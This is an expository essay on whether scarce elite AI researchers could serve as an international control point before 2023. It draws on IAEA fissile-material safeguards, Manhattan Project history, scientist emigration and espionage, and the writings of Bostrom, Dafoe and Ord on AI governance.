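# Scarce AI Research Talent as a Proposed Control Point Before 2023

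## What a control point is and why researchers were a candidate

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes data, software, specialized computer chips and people who know how to combine them. Before 2023, analysts of AI policy asked whether governments could limit the technology by limiting one of these inputs, much as they limit nuclear weapons by monitoring uranium and plutonium. A control point is an input that developers need, that is scarce, and that governments can monitor well enough to restrict the technology by restricting the input. One candidate was elite researchers, the people able to advance the state of the art in AI. They are a much smaller group than the wider AI workforce, which applies methods that others have invented.

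Most people who wrote about AI "talent" before 2023 wanted more researchers for their own country and did not propose a treaty on researchers. The idea that the scarcity of researchers might let states restrain AI together was mostly implicit. Judging that idea first requires understanding the role nuclear material plays in arms control.

### The fissile-material model

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction of splitting atoms, and only certain isotopes of uranium and plutonium, called fissile materials, can sustain one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group that works on reducing the stockpiles, considers controlling these materials critical to disarmament and to keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists and additional states.

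Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both hard to produce. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs, and the rest is chemically almost identical to it. Separating the two is called enrichment, which the Union of Concerned Scientists describes in *Fissile Materials Basics* as the main barrier to weapon-usable uranium. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90 percent or more. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the irradiated uranium. Few countries run enrichment or reprocessing plants.

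A bomb program also needs designs and people to carry them out. But designs are information, which is easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites historical cases in which access to weapon designs was not enough for a state to build a weapon. International inspectors therefore track the material rather than the scientists.

Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency checks the declaration. Much of the checking is bookkeeping. The stock expected at the end of a period is the stock at the start, plus what the plant received or produced, minus what it shipped or lost. Inspectors measure the actual stock, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for". Seals, surveillance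 equipment and laboratory samples guard against cheating. The agency's glossary of safeguards terms (2022 edition) lists the ways a state might cheat, including falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

Because no measurement is perfect, inspectors need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, or uranium enriched below 20 percent containing 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts. Its estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to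 three months if the material is still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The amount and the time together determine how often inspectors must visit.

Critics think the thresholds are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the figure for the minimum needed to make a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that number, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers chronically too small. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium. The critics and the IAEA disagree seriously about how safe the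 world is, but both accept that the thresholds should be set in kilograms.

The system has also missed undeclared material and activities in states that had signed comprehensive agreements. After these were discovered, the IAEA widened its methods in the 1990s. It now evaluates a state's nuclear activities as a whole, whereas before it concentrated on the plants the state had declared.

### Six tests for a control point

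Several properties together make fissile material suitable for inspection, and any other input can be checked for each of them.

| Test | Question | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Can anyone build the technology without it? | No nuclear weapon works without it |
| Scarcity | Is it hard to obtain or produce? | Enrichment and reprocessing are difficult and expensive |
| Excludability | Can those who have it deny it to others? | Supplier states keep common lists of materials and equipment that they export only under safeguards |
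| Detectability | Would an outsider notice that someone has it? | It comes from industrial plants, gives off radiation and leaves traces in environmental samples |
| Countability | Can inspectors put a figure on it that all parties accept? | They weigh it and measure its enrichment |
| Lack of substitutes | Can a developer make up for having less of it with something else? | The few alternatives are also nuclear materials, and the IAEA monitors them |

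Detectability is different from countability. A satellite photograph may reveal an enrichment plant without showing how many kilograms it has produced. Necessity is also different from lack of substitutes. A bomb needs some fissile material, but it need not be plutonium, so a regime that covered only plutonium would push bomb makers toward uranium. The IAEA has had to consider less common substitutes too. Around 1999, its governing board considered neptunium and americium, two other elements that reactors produce. The board judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically none from americium at the time, but the agency still asked 39 states in writing what stocks they held.

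Sastry and colleagues later set out four properties that make an AI input governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. These correspond closely to four of the six tests, and Sastry and colleagues use them to argue for controls on chips. They also acknowledge the limits of the nuclear comparison. Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, while a capable AI model has many. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent to the release of a trained model, which a person with moderate skill can then run without the enormous computing resources used to train it.

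*The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, had already described AI as software and as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with a blurry line between civilian and military use. Finished AI systems are files that anyone can copy, so an inspector would struggle to count them. That is a reason to look instead at what goes into them.

### The AI triad and the people outside it

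In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (August 2020), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ben Buchanan drew up the list of inputs that much of the later policy literature adopted. He summarized the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The algorithm is the procedure, the data are the examples it learns from, and computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity (and the chips that supply it) on which the procedure runs. A machine learning system works out its own patterns, unlike older systems such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and relied heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied.

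Buchanan's main example is GPT-3, a text generator from the AI company OpenAI. Engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, to predict the next word. Then they ran it on high-performance computers for days while its predictions improved. This account includes all three parts of the triad, but the engineers who collected and filtered the text and devised the algorithm are not one of those parts.

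Other writers included people among the requirements for AI. Sastry and colleagues keep the triad and add that all three inputs require human capital, since people produce the data, write the algorithms, design the chips and run the training. Their best example is the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but contributed a new idea. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) likewise treats talent as the human capital needed to produce AI, and includes data curation in the "software side" of that work, along with the design of models and training algorithms.

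The strongest statement of the point before 2023 came from CSET. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) wrote that algorithms, computing hardware and data are all "ultimately useless without highly skilled people" who can work with them, and that such people are scarce. If both claims hold, researchers pass the first two tests, which explains why they looked like a candidate. But the first claim does not show that counting researchers is the way to control AI. Hospitals and oil refineries are useless without skilled people too, and nobody concludes that counting surgeons or engineers is the way to control medicine or petrol. The sentence also leaves open which people it means. Zwetsloot and colleagues complained that "AI workforce" could cover anyone from a researcher fit to lead a laboratory to an entry-level programmer, and that published head counts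 differed more than tenfold as a result.

### Bottlenecks and control points

Cronin (2016), in *The dynamic forces shaping AI*, had already distinguished what AI development needs from what is scarce. He wrote that it needs data, compute, algorithms and talent, but that anyone could download the algorithms for free and rent compute for about a dollar an hour. Talent was much harder to find, because few people could work fluently with the best methods and fewer still could advance them. Only large data sets were scarcer. Cronin expected this ranking to shift, partly because a shortage of experts would draw more people into the field or push developers toward methods that less specialized workers could handle. By contrast, uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium however much anyone is willing to pay.

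Cronin ranked bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits progress, whether or not anyone can control it. In a bakery, for example, the number of loaves usually depends on how fast the baker works, so the baker is the bottleneck. But a wartime ministry that wants to ration bread rations flour, because flour comes from a few mills in sacks of known weight. It can do this even if flour was plentiful the week before. Anyone who chose a control point from Cronin's list by scarcity alone would have picked data or talent and passed over compute, the input that governments later found easiest to restrict.

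Writers on AI talent often use the word "bottleneck" in this loose way. Zwetsloot and colleagues quote Ian Goodfellow, formerly one of Google's leading machine learning scientists, who called visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". His complaint suggests that a government can hamper the laboratories on its own soil by keeping people out. It is weaker evidence that a government can slow AI down in general, because Zwetsloot and colleagues also report that Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others responded to such problems by opening AI centers in other countries and hiring there.

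### National advantage and international control

Much of this literature also conflates two aims. One is national advantage, which means winning researchers for one's own country and perhaps keeping them from a rival. The other is international control, which means limiting AI everywhere by agreement. CSET was concerned with national advantage when it called human capital "a key determinant of nations' strength in AI" and recommended easier immigration. So was Buchanan in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, where he described advanced compute as a point of leverage between nations. CNAS (2025) still used this vocabulary when it presented compute as the most effective American lever over AI, for the purpose of preserving an American lead. Talk of levers can sound like arms control, but one country's leverage over others is different from a limit that binds every country.

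Suppose a gifted student from Shanghai earns a doctorate in California and takes a job there. China has lost a researcher to the United States, but the world has as much AI expertise as before, or slightly more because she is now better trained. A policy that attracted a thousand students like her could give the United States a great advantage, but it would not limit AI at all.

The two aims also require different things of the input. A government seeking an advantage needs researchers to be necessary and scarce, and needs some power to attract them or shut them out, but it does not have to prove to anyone how many it has. Parties to an agreement do, because each will want to know that the others are keeping their word. These checks, called verification, depend on detectability and countability. An agreement also fails if a party can honor the limit on one input and make up the loss with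 another. Baker (2023) addressed this second aim in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He studied how verification had worked under three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. He called for preparation in methods of inspecting hardware.

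## Scientists in the Manhattan Project and what AI writers drew from them

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1945. It depended on a few thousand scientists, including some of the best physicists to have fled fascist Europe, as well as on the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors now track. Writers on AI have often returned to the project because historians have documented in detail how governments recruited, guarded and sometimes lost the people behind a dangerous technology.

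### How many scientists it took

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) compiles figures on the Manhattan Project's size. Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it for people thinking about AI and other technologies that might matter as much. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand people in the United States. Working conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Roughly two thirds of the labor went into construction.

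The United States spent $1.83 billion on the atomic bomb between the discovery of fission (the splitting of atomic nuclei) and the end of the war, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants enriched uranium, accounted for 60 percent of this, and the plutonium works at Hanford for another 20 percent. All the scientific work, including the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 8 percent.

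The Manhattan Project never took a careful census of its scientists, so their exact number is unknown. Ord relies on an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, or one or two percent of everyone who worked on the project, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. The number is uncertain even though the scientists worked for a single government program under wartime security. Historians have more exact figures for the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, which held 64 kg enriched to 80 percent.

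Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Grind is steady progress made by spending money and hiring less skilled workers. Insight is the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and money could not buy much more of it during the war. Radar and other military projects also needed scientists, and Ord thinks no country could have found many more elite scientists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

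The plutonium for the bomb contained an impurity that could set off the chain reaction too early, so the simple design that worked for uranium, which fires one piece of metal at another, would have fizzled. The designers instead had to crush a ball of plutonium inward with carefully shaped explosives, a technique called implosion. Ord judges that they probably would not have managed it in time without three immigrant experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

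Before 1942, a lack of political support held back the American bomb project more than a shortage of scientists did, although elite scientists were scarce throughout the war. Many of the key physicists were already in the country in 1939, but a badly run committee oversaw their work until late 1942. The government spent only about $15 million in that time, and more than a hundred times as much in the following three years.

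### The refugees and Germany's loss

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission. Enrico Fermi, who fled Mussolini's Italy, led the American work on reactor design. Hans Bethe, who lost his university post in Germany under the Nazis' racial laws, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

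Szilard also tried to control the technology by persuading other scientists to keep quiet. In 1939 he urged Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish on the chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team published two papers in *Nature* that spring, the second of which showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a nuclear project in the war office followed immediately. Szilard's campaign failed because it needed everyone who understood the subject to cooperate, and the Paris team did not.

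Szilard later had more success in persuading physicists to keep their work secret. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite slows neutrons well enough for use in a reactor, and Louis Turner held back a paper on what turned out to be the route to a plutonium bomb. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never found their mistake, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Szilard's secrecy probably helped to keep the Germans dependent on heavy water, but he notes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

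In Britain, two refugees from Nazi rule, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. An earlier published estimate had been 44 tons. Their memorandum to the British government started the British program. When the British sent their results to Washington, the head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first to Oliphant.

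Germany lost many scientists by persecuting them. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won Nobel prizes, or later would, left shortly after Hitler took power. So did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933. Ord considers the resulting lack of exceptional scientists the main thing that might have made Germany unable to build a bomb. Germany had supported its program politically from early on, and it had enough industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project.

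It's harder to show that the loss of scientists kept Germany from building the bomb. The physicists who stayed worked out the potential of plutonium by July 1940. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg, one of the program's leaders, realized after the war that this result could have justified a much larger effort, but the physicists never made the case for one. Even the graphite error is ambiguous evidence, because British scientists made the same mistake despite having gained some of the refugees, and learned of it only because the Americans told them.

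The emigration of physicists from Germany also did not slow the bomb's development worldwide. It brought expertise to the countries that built the weapon and gave the refugees a strong reason to help. Frisch later explained that he had continued because some German scientists had very probably had the same idea.

### What the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the first detailed American plan for international control in March 1946. Five consultants wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, which the Secretary of State had asked to study the question. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the consultants, and one of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

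The consultants first considered a scheme in which states would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check their mines and plants. They unanimously rejected it as inadequate. Civilian and military nuclear work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to establish what a plant's owners intended to do with its product. One large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors.

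Those inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments. Barnard and colleagues thought it would be "especially important to check the location and employment of scientists", and of many technologists and probably students. This early description of a regime that monitors talent was part of the report's case against relying on inspection. The consultants expected Americans to find such prying as obnoxious as anyone else would, and doubted that competent people would want to do it.

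The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. States and companies could do the safer work, such as running small research reactors on fuel leased from the authority. The authority would first treat that fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon.

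Ownership by the authority was supposed to make inspection much simpler. If states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still find out where the ore is going, but if only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The same reasoning applied to enrichment plants and large reactors.

Handing over uranium mines has no obvious equivalent for scientists, because a state could give up all its mines and still have an economy, but it could hardly give up all its physicists. A physicist working in a country is also much weaker evidence of a weapons program than a forbidden mine, since the same training is used in medicine, power generation and weapons.

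The plan therefore left most research alone. The authority would have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. All other research would remain open to universities, companies and governments, and the authority would encourage it. Barnard and colleagues wrote that attempts to confine human inquiry were doomed to failure and led to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars".

Scientists were essential to the plan as members of the authority's own staff. An inspector can't sensibly search for a factory if he has never heard of the process it uses. Barnard and colleagues feared that a pure police force would attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition squads, and that it would soon fall behind the people it was policing. So the authority was to recruit physicists, chemists, geologists and engineers from many countries and give them interesting research to do. They would visit national laboratories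 as colleagues who could offer advice, and would learn what was going on there.

The consultants divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. They expected the United States to lose both, because other countries would catch up within five to twenty years whatever it did. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to negotiate the plan might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb program by up to a year.

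But telling other countries the theory would not give them practical experience of building a bomb. The consultants counted the large group of Americans with that experience among the country's advantages, alongside its stockpiles and plants. They were willing to let this expertise spread under international control because they meant to control the uranium. Their plan required the international authority to build similar facilities in other countries and gradually train skilled people there.

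The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The authority was never created, so nobody has tested whether it could have attracted the scientists it needed or kept their national loyalties from influencing its work.

### Fuchs, Qian and knowledge that left with people

By the time the consultants wrote their report, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One of its sources, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was still working at Los Alamos. Fuchs was a German Communist who had escaped from the Nazis to Britain. He joined the British nuclear program in 1941, began spying for the Soviet Union, and went to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in 1949. British investigators identified Fuchs with the help of decrypted Soviet cables, and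 he confessed in 1950.

According to Ord, a common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. The stolen documents were useful because the Soviet Union had physicists who could understand and check them. Information alone could go unnoticed. An American team published its discovery of the element neptunium, an important clue to plutonium, in 1940, but Soviet scientists found the paper only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

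A closer watch on elite scientists might have caught Fuchs, but it would have missed other Soviet sources. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the explosives used for implosion. George Koval was a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. John Cairncross, private secretary to a government minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's early research in 1941. None of them would have appeared on a list of researchers able to advance the field.

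Espionage also undermined the attempt to control materials. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain had secured about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and enriching it required an enormous industrial effort. Soviet spies then reported that a reactor running on unenriched uranium could make plutonium for a bomb. This method still required uranium, but it was easier than enrichment.

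Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. This secrecy made the researchers detectable to anyone reading the journals, although it didn't show how far they had got or how many others had joined them.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that his scientists would return to their universities after the war, and that he could protect some particular secrets but not the general knowledge of thousands of people. He therefore commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, and released it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described much of the project but left out implosion and other key details. Scientists could then discuss what was in the report, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the rest.

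Qian Xuesen's career shows a different problem. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, advised the US government during and after the war and interrogated captured German rocket engineers for it. During the anti-Communist scare that followed, officials accused him of disloyalty without proving it. They withdrew his security clearance in 1950 and kept him in the country for about five years, partly because they feared what he might do for China. In 1955 they expelled him, and he went on to found China's missile and space programs.

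Many writers on talent treat Qian's deportation as a warning against driving scientists away. In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Rehman (2025) quotes former Navy Secretary Dan Kimball calling it "the stupidest thing this country ever did." The lesson for control is somewhat different, because the United States had Qian in its power for years, and neither holding him nor deporting him removed the risk that his knowledge posed. But the Soviet Union also gave China missiles and technical training in the late 1950s, so China would probably have had a missile program without Qian, though perhaps a slower one.

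Knowledge could also spread through civilian work. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Dutch uranium enrichment industry in the 1970s and took what he had learned about centrifuges home to Pakistan's weapons program. Centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning, had failed in the Manhattan Project. After the war, small teams made them work, and their better method replaced a great deal of industrial labor. Ord estimates that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the methods used at Oak Ridge.

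### Seizing scientists and paying them

Governments have sometimes treated scientists as a resource to capture. After Germany's defeat, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists under Operation Paperclip. Rehman also describes a Soviet operation that forced about 3,000 German scientists, engineers and craftsmen onto trains heading east with their families. Hundreds of Germans then worked on the Soviet nuclear program at a secret institute near Sukhumi in Georgia. States have also used or planned violence against scientists. In 1944 the United States had a plan to shoot Heisenberg if he seemed close to a bomb, and in 2020 the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed.

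The main attempt to manage weapons scientists by agreement came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet laboratories had employed tens of thousands of weapons specialists, and many suddenly had little or no pay. Western governments worried that some would sell their skills to Iran, North Korea or other states that wanted weapons of mass destruction.

In 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It started work in 1994, and a similar center opened in Kyiv. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, foreign governments chose which ones to fund, and the center paid the scientists directly. Over the years these grants supported tens of thousands of people.

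There is some evidence that the money helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for a 2005 article in *International Security*. Around a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. However, their answers were about hypothetical behavior, and scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway.

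The centers could make staying attractive, but they could not stop anyone from leaving. Many grant holders worked on the projects only part of the time, and the centers could not reliably tell what they did with the rest. The arrangement also depended on Russia's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the Moscow center later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

This would be hard to copy for AI. A modest grant meant a lot to a Russian physicist whose laboratory had stopped paying him. Companies compete to hire leading AI researchers, so a fund that paid them to stay out of dangerous work would have to outbid those companies. It would also have to decide what counted as dangerous, when the same skills are useful for many ordinary products.

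### How AI writers used the record

Ord's main practical lesson is about secrecy, and he doesn't propose controlling AI through its researchers. He expects that even if an AI developer's security matched that of Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterward might therefore have almost no lead in which to do the safety work. Ord concludes that safety research has to happen alongside other AI research.

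Ord considers the objection that the Soviet Union was a special case because it had invested heavily in spying and communism appealed to many educated people in the West. He partly accepts this, but guesses that spying will continue to work. He suggests that a belief in open technology might lead some people to leak AI research, as communism led some physicists to leak nuclear research.

How much a leak matters depends on what keeps the leading developer ahead. A single conversation can give away a clever idea but not a large advantage in compute. Practical experience is somewhere in between, since much of it is hard to write down and tends to spread only when experienced people move. The Soviet Union partly overcame this by stealing detailed information, perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages of it.

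Ord also lists many individuals who may have changed the course of the bomb's development, in some cases by a year or more. He warns that the list favors people whose actions are easy to see and happened to have large effects. It is weak support for controlling a technology through a few key people, because a government trying to control the bomb in 1938 could not have drawn it up. The list includes Oliphant, who mattered because of a flight he took, and Cairncross, who mattered because of the files he saw in his job.

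Rehman draws a much more competitive lesson, that the United States should keep its AI talent, attract more from abroad and draw talent away from its rivals. To keep people, he favors banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies, and he would like the public to disapprove of such jobs as it does of retired Western pilots training the Chinese air force. To attract more, he would give a green card to every foreign student who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university.

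Rehman cites Russia as an example of a missed chance to weaken a rival. More than 100,000 information technology specialists left the country soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most went to Central Asia or to neighbors such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because the United States and European countries would not give them visas. Russia has since won many back with cheap mortgages and exemptions from the draft. The episode supports Rehman's claim that governments can influence where experts go. It also shows that such gains can reverse quickly, which would complicate any agreement that limited how many experts a country had.

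Rehman condemns Qian's expulsion and warns against racial profiling, yet he also wants Chinese- and Russian-born AI scientists to go through a "draconian" naturalization and clearance process to stay in the United States. Stricter vetting helps only if it can tell spies from other scientists, and the nuclear record isn't encouraging. Qian lost his clearance on suspicion, while Fuchs passed the Allied checks and leaked bomb secrets.

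The comparison between the bomb and AI has wider limits, several of which Ord acknowledges. The Manhattan Project was a single secret government program during a total war. AI research has involved competing companies and open academic work, and its researchers have published papers and moved between employers. A stolen bomb design was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an AI researcher who leaves can often get the necessary compute by joining another company.

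### Could an AI Manhattan Project clear its staff?

By 2025 some people in Washington and Silicon Valley were calling for a government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That year, AI Frontiers' commentary *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* looked at what it would take to protect one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a system able to do essentially all human cognitive work.) The commentary objected that the project might be unable to clear many of the people it most wanted to hire, because a standard government background check can take months or years and, by some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China.

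The figure is based on where researchers took their first degree, and it covers the top fifth of researchers worldwide, including those who work in China and would never apply to an American project. The share among people whom such a project could realistically hire may be quite different. Even so, the project would face a choice like the one the Allies faced with refugee physicists, between accepting some risk of disloyalty and doing without some of the best people.

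AI researchers also have alternatives that the wartime physicists lacked. Los Alamos staff lived behind fences, and officials monitored their contact with the outside world. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go work at a startup. To close off that option, a government would have to restrict private employers as well as its own staff.

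Sella Nevo, who led a report on AI security at the research organization RAND, thinks the problem is smaller than it looks because only small groups would have to work under the strictest conditions. The report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services. In his view, that level would apply only to the most sensitive parts of a project, and most employees would not need direct access to the most advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

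This is a good answer if the main worry is that someone will steal the weights. It's much less reassuring about ideas, because a researcher without access to the weights may still know how the developers trained the model, and can take that knowledge to another employer.

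## Early claims that a small group of researchers was decisive, 2014 to 2020

Between 2014 and 2020, some writers on AI suggested that a government could learn who was building advanced systems by watching the people able to build them. Others thought that researchers could restrain the technology by refusing to work on parts of it, because their employers would struggle to replace them. Both approaches depend on there being few such researchers, and companies that tried to count the world's AI experts in those years reached very different totals.

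### Bostrom on watching researchers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether governments would notice that someone was about to build a machine far more intelligent than people. He thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone expected such a machine soon. If prestigious scientists came to think there was a substantial chance of one, he expected the major agencies to start monitoring the groups and individuals who seemed to be doing relevant research. A government could then quickly nationalize any project that made enough progress, and might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

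A government that wanted to follow the leading project could watch the few projects with the most resources, but one that wanted to stop all work outside authorized institutions would have to search much more widely, because many small projects and individuals could make at least some progress. Bostrom also thought AI research would be harder to monitor than work that needs a lot of equipment, such as an attempt to copy a human brain in software, because an AI researcher needed only a personal computer and could do some of the theory with pen and paper.

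Bostrom wrote that it "would not be too difficult to identify most capable individuals" with a serious and long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence. This is plausible, since AI researchers publish under their own names and speak at conferences, though someone who had never published would be harder to find.

Bostrom's claim is about finding people, and he did not argue that a government could count them exactly or stop them from working. Finding most of the capable people may be enough to follow a field, but a government trying to prevent all unauthorized work would worry about the ones it had missed. A search for people with a long-standing interest in AI would also miss a talented physicist who had taken it up recently. And Bostrom was predicting what intelligence agencies would do for their own governments, which is easier than convincing a foreign government that the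 list is complete.

Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes these predictions at length and finds them politically naive. He objects that Bostrom writes as if technology firms did not already have close ties to national security agencies. If Carrigan is right, a government might hear about a leading project from the company running it and have less need to track individual researchers. But these ties would not help it find the small, independent projects that worried Bostrom.

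### Talent in Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance* (2018), Bostrom's colleague Allan Dafoe set out questions for a new field that would study how humanity could manage advanced AI. He suggested that the key inputs to AI progress were compute, talent, data, insight and money, but he didn't rank them. He asked whether anyone could measure each input or find a useful proxy for it, and how much of it each company and country had.

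Dafoe's list separates insight from talent. The distinction matters for control because once a researcher has published an idea, other people can use it wherever she works and whether or not a government is watching her. Most basic AI research was open in 2018, which Dafoe attributed to a strong ethos of openness and to researchers' wish for recognition.

He also gave a simple formula that helps to explain how a small group might be decisive. Suppose progress depends on three inputs, X, Y and Z, and equals whichever is smallest:

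f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

If X is 0 and Y and Z are 1, there is no progress, and doubling Y or Z changes nothing. Raising X to 1 raises progress to 1. If X is talent, the few people who have it determine how fast the field moves.

Dafoe did not say that X was talent, though, and the formula would make compute just as decisive if compute were the smallest input. It also assumes that one input can't replace another, but a laboratory might use a large computer to test hundreds of designs when it can't hire someone with the experience to guess which one will work. Dafoe asked how far performance grows with compute, data and other things that money can buy, and how quickly a newcomer could buy them. Better evidence on whether talent was the limiting input came only from 2021 on.

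Dafoe cited a trend that already counted against Bostrom's picture of the researcher with a personal computer. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had found that the compute used to train leading AI systems was doubling every three and a half months, or growing roughly elevenfold each year. Projects at the front of the field therefore needed more and more physical equipment, which Bostrom had thought would make such projects easier to monitor.

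Dafoe discussed talent mainly as something countries compete for. He asked whether a country such as Canada could keep the benefits of its spending on AI, or whether talent inevitably moves to existing leaders such as Silicon Valley. He noted that the AI company DeepMind had opened two offices in Canada, which suggested some well-informed people thought places outside the leading hubs were worth the investment. The answer also matters for control, because the American government would have a good deal of power over the best researchers if they all gathered in California, but several governments would have to act together if they spread out.

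Dafoe described four kinds of international body that might prevent an AI race. The weakest would only set safety standards, a stronger one would also check compliance, as the IAEA does, and a third would have the means to enforce the rules. The strongest, which he modeled on the Atomic Development Authority of 1946, would control the "dangerous materials" and hold a monopoly on militarily important AI. Dafoe did not suggest that any of these bodies should count or license researchers. When he asked how a state might close off AI, he gave compute as an example of an asset.

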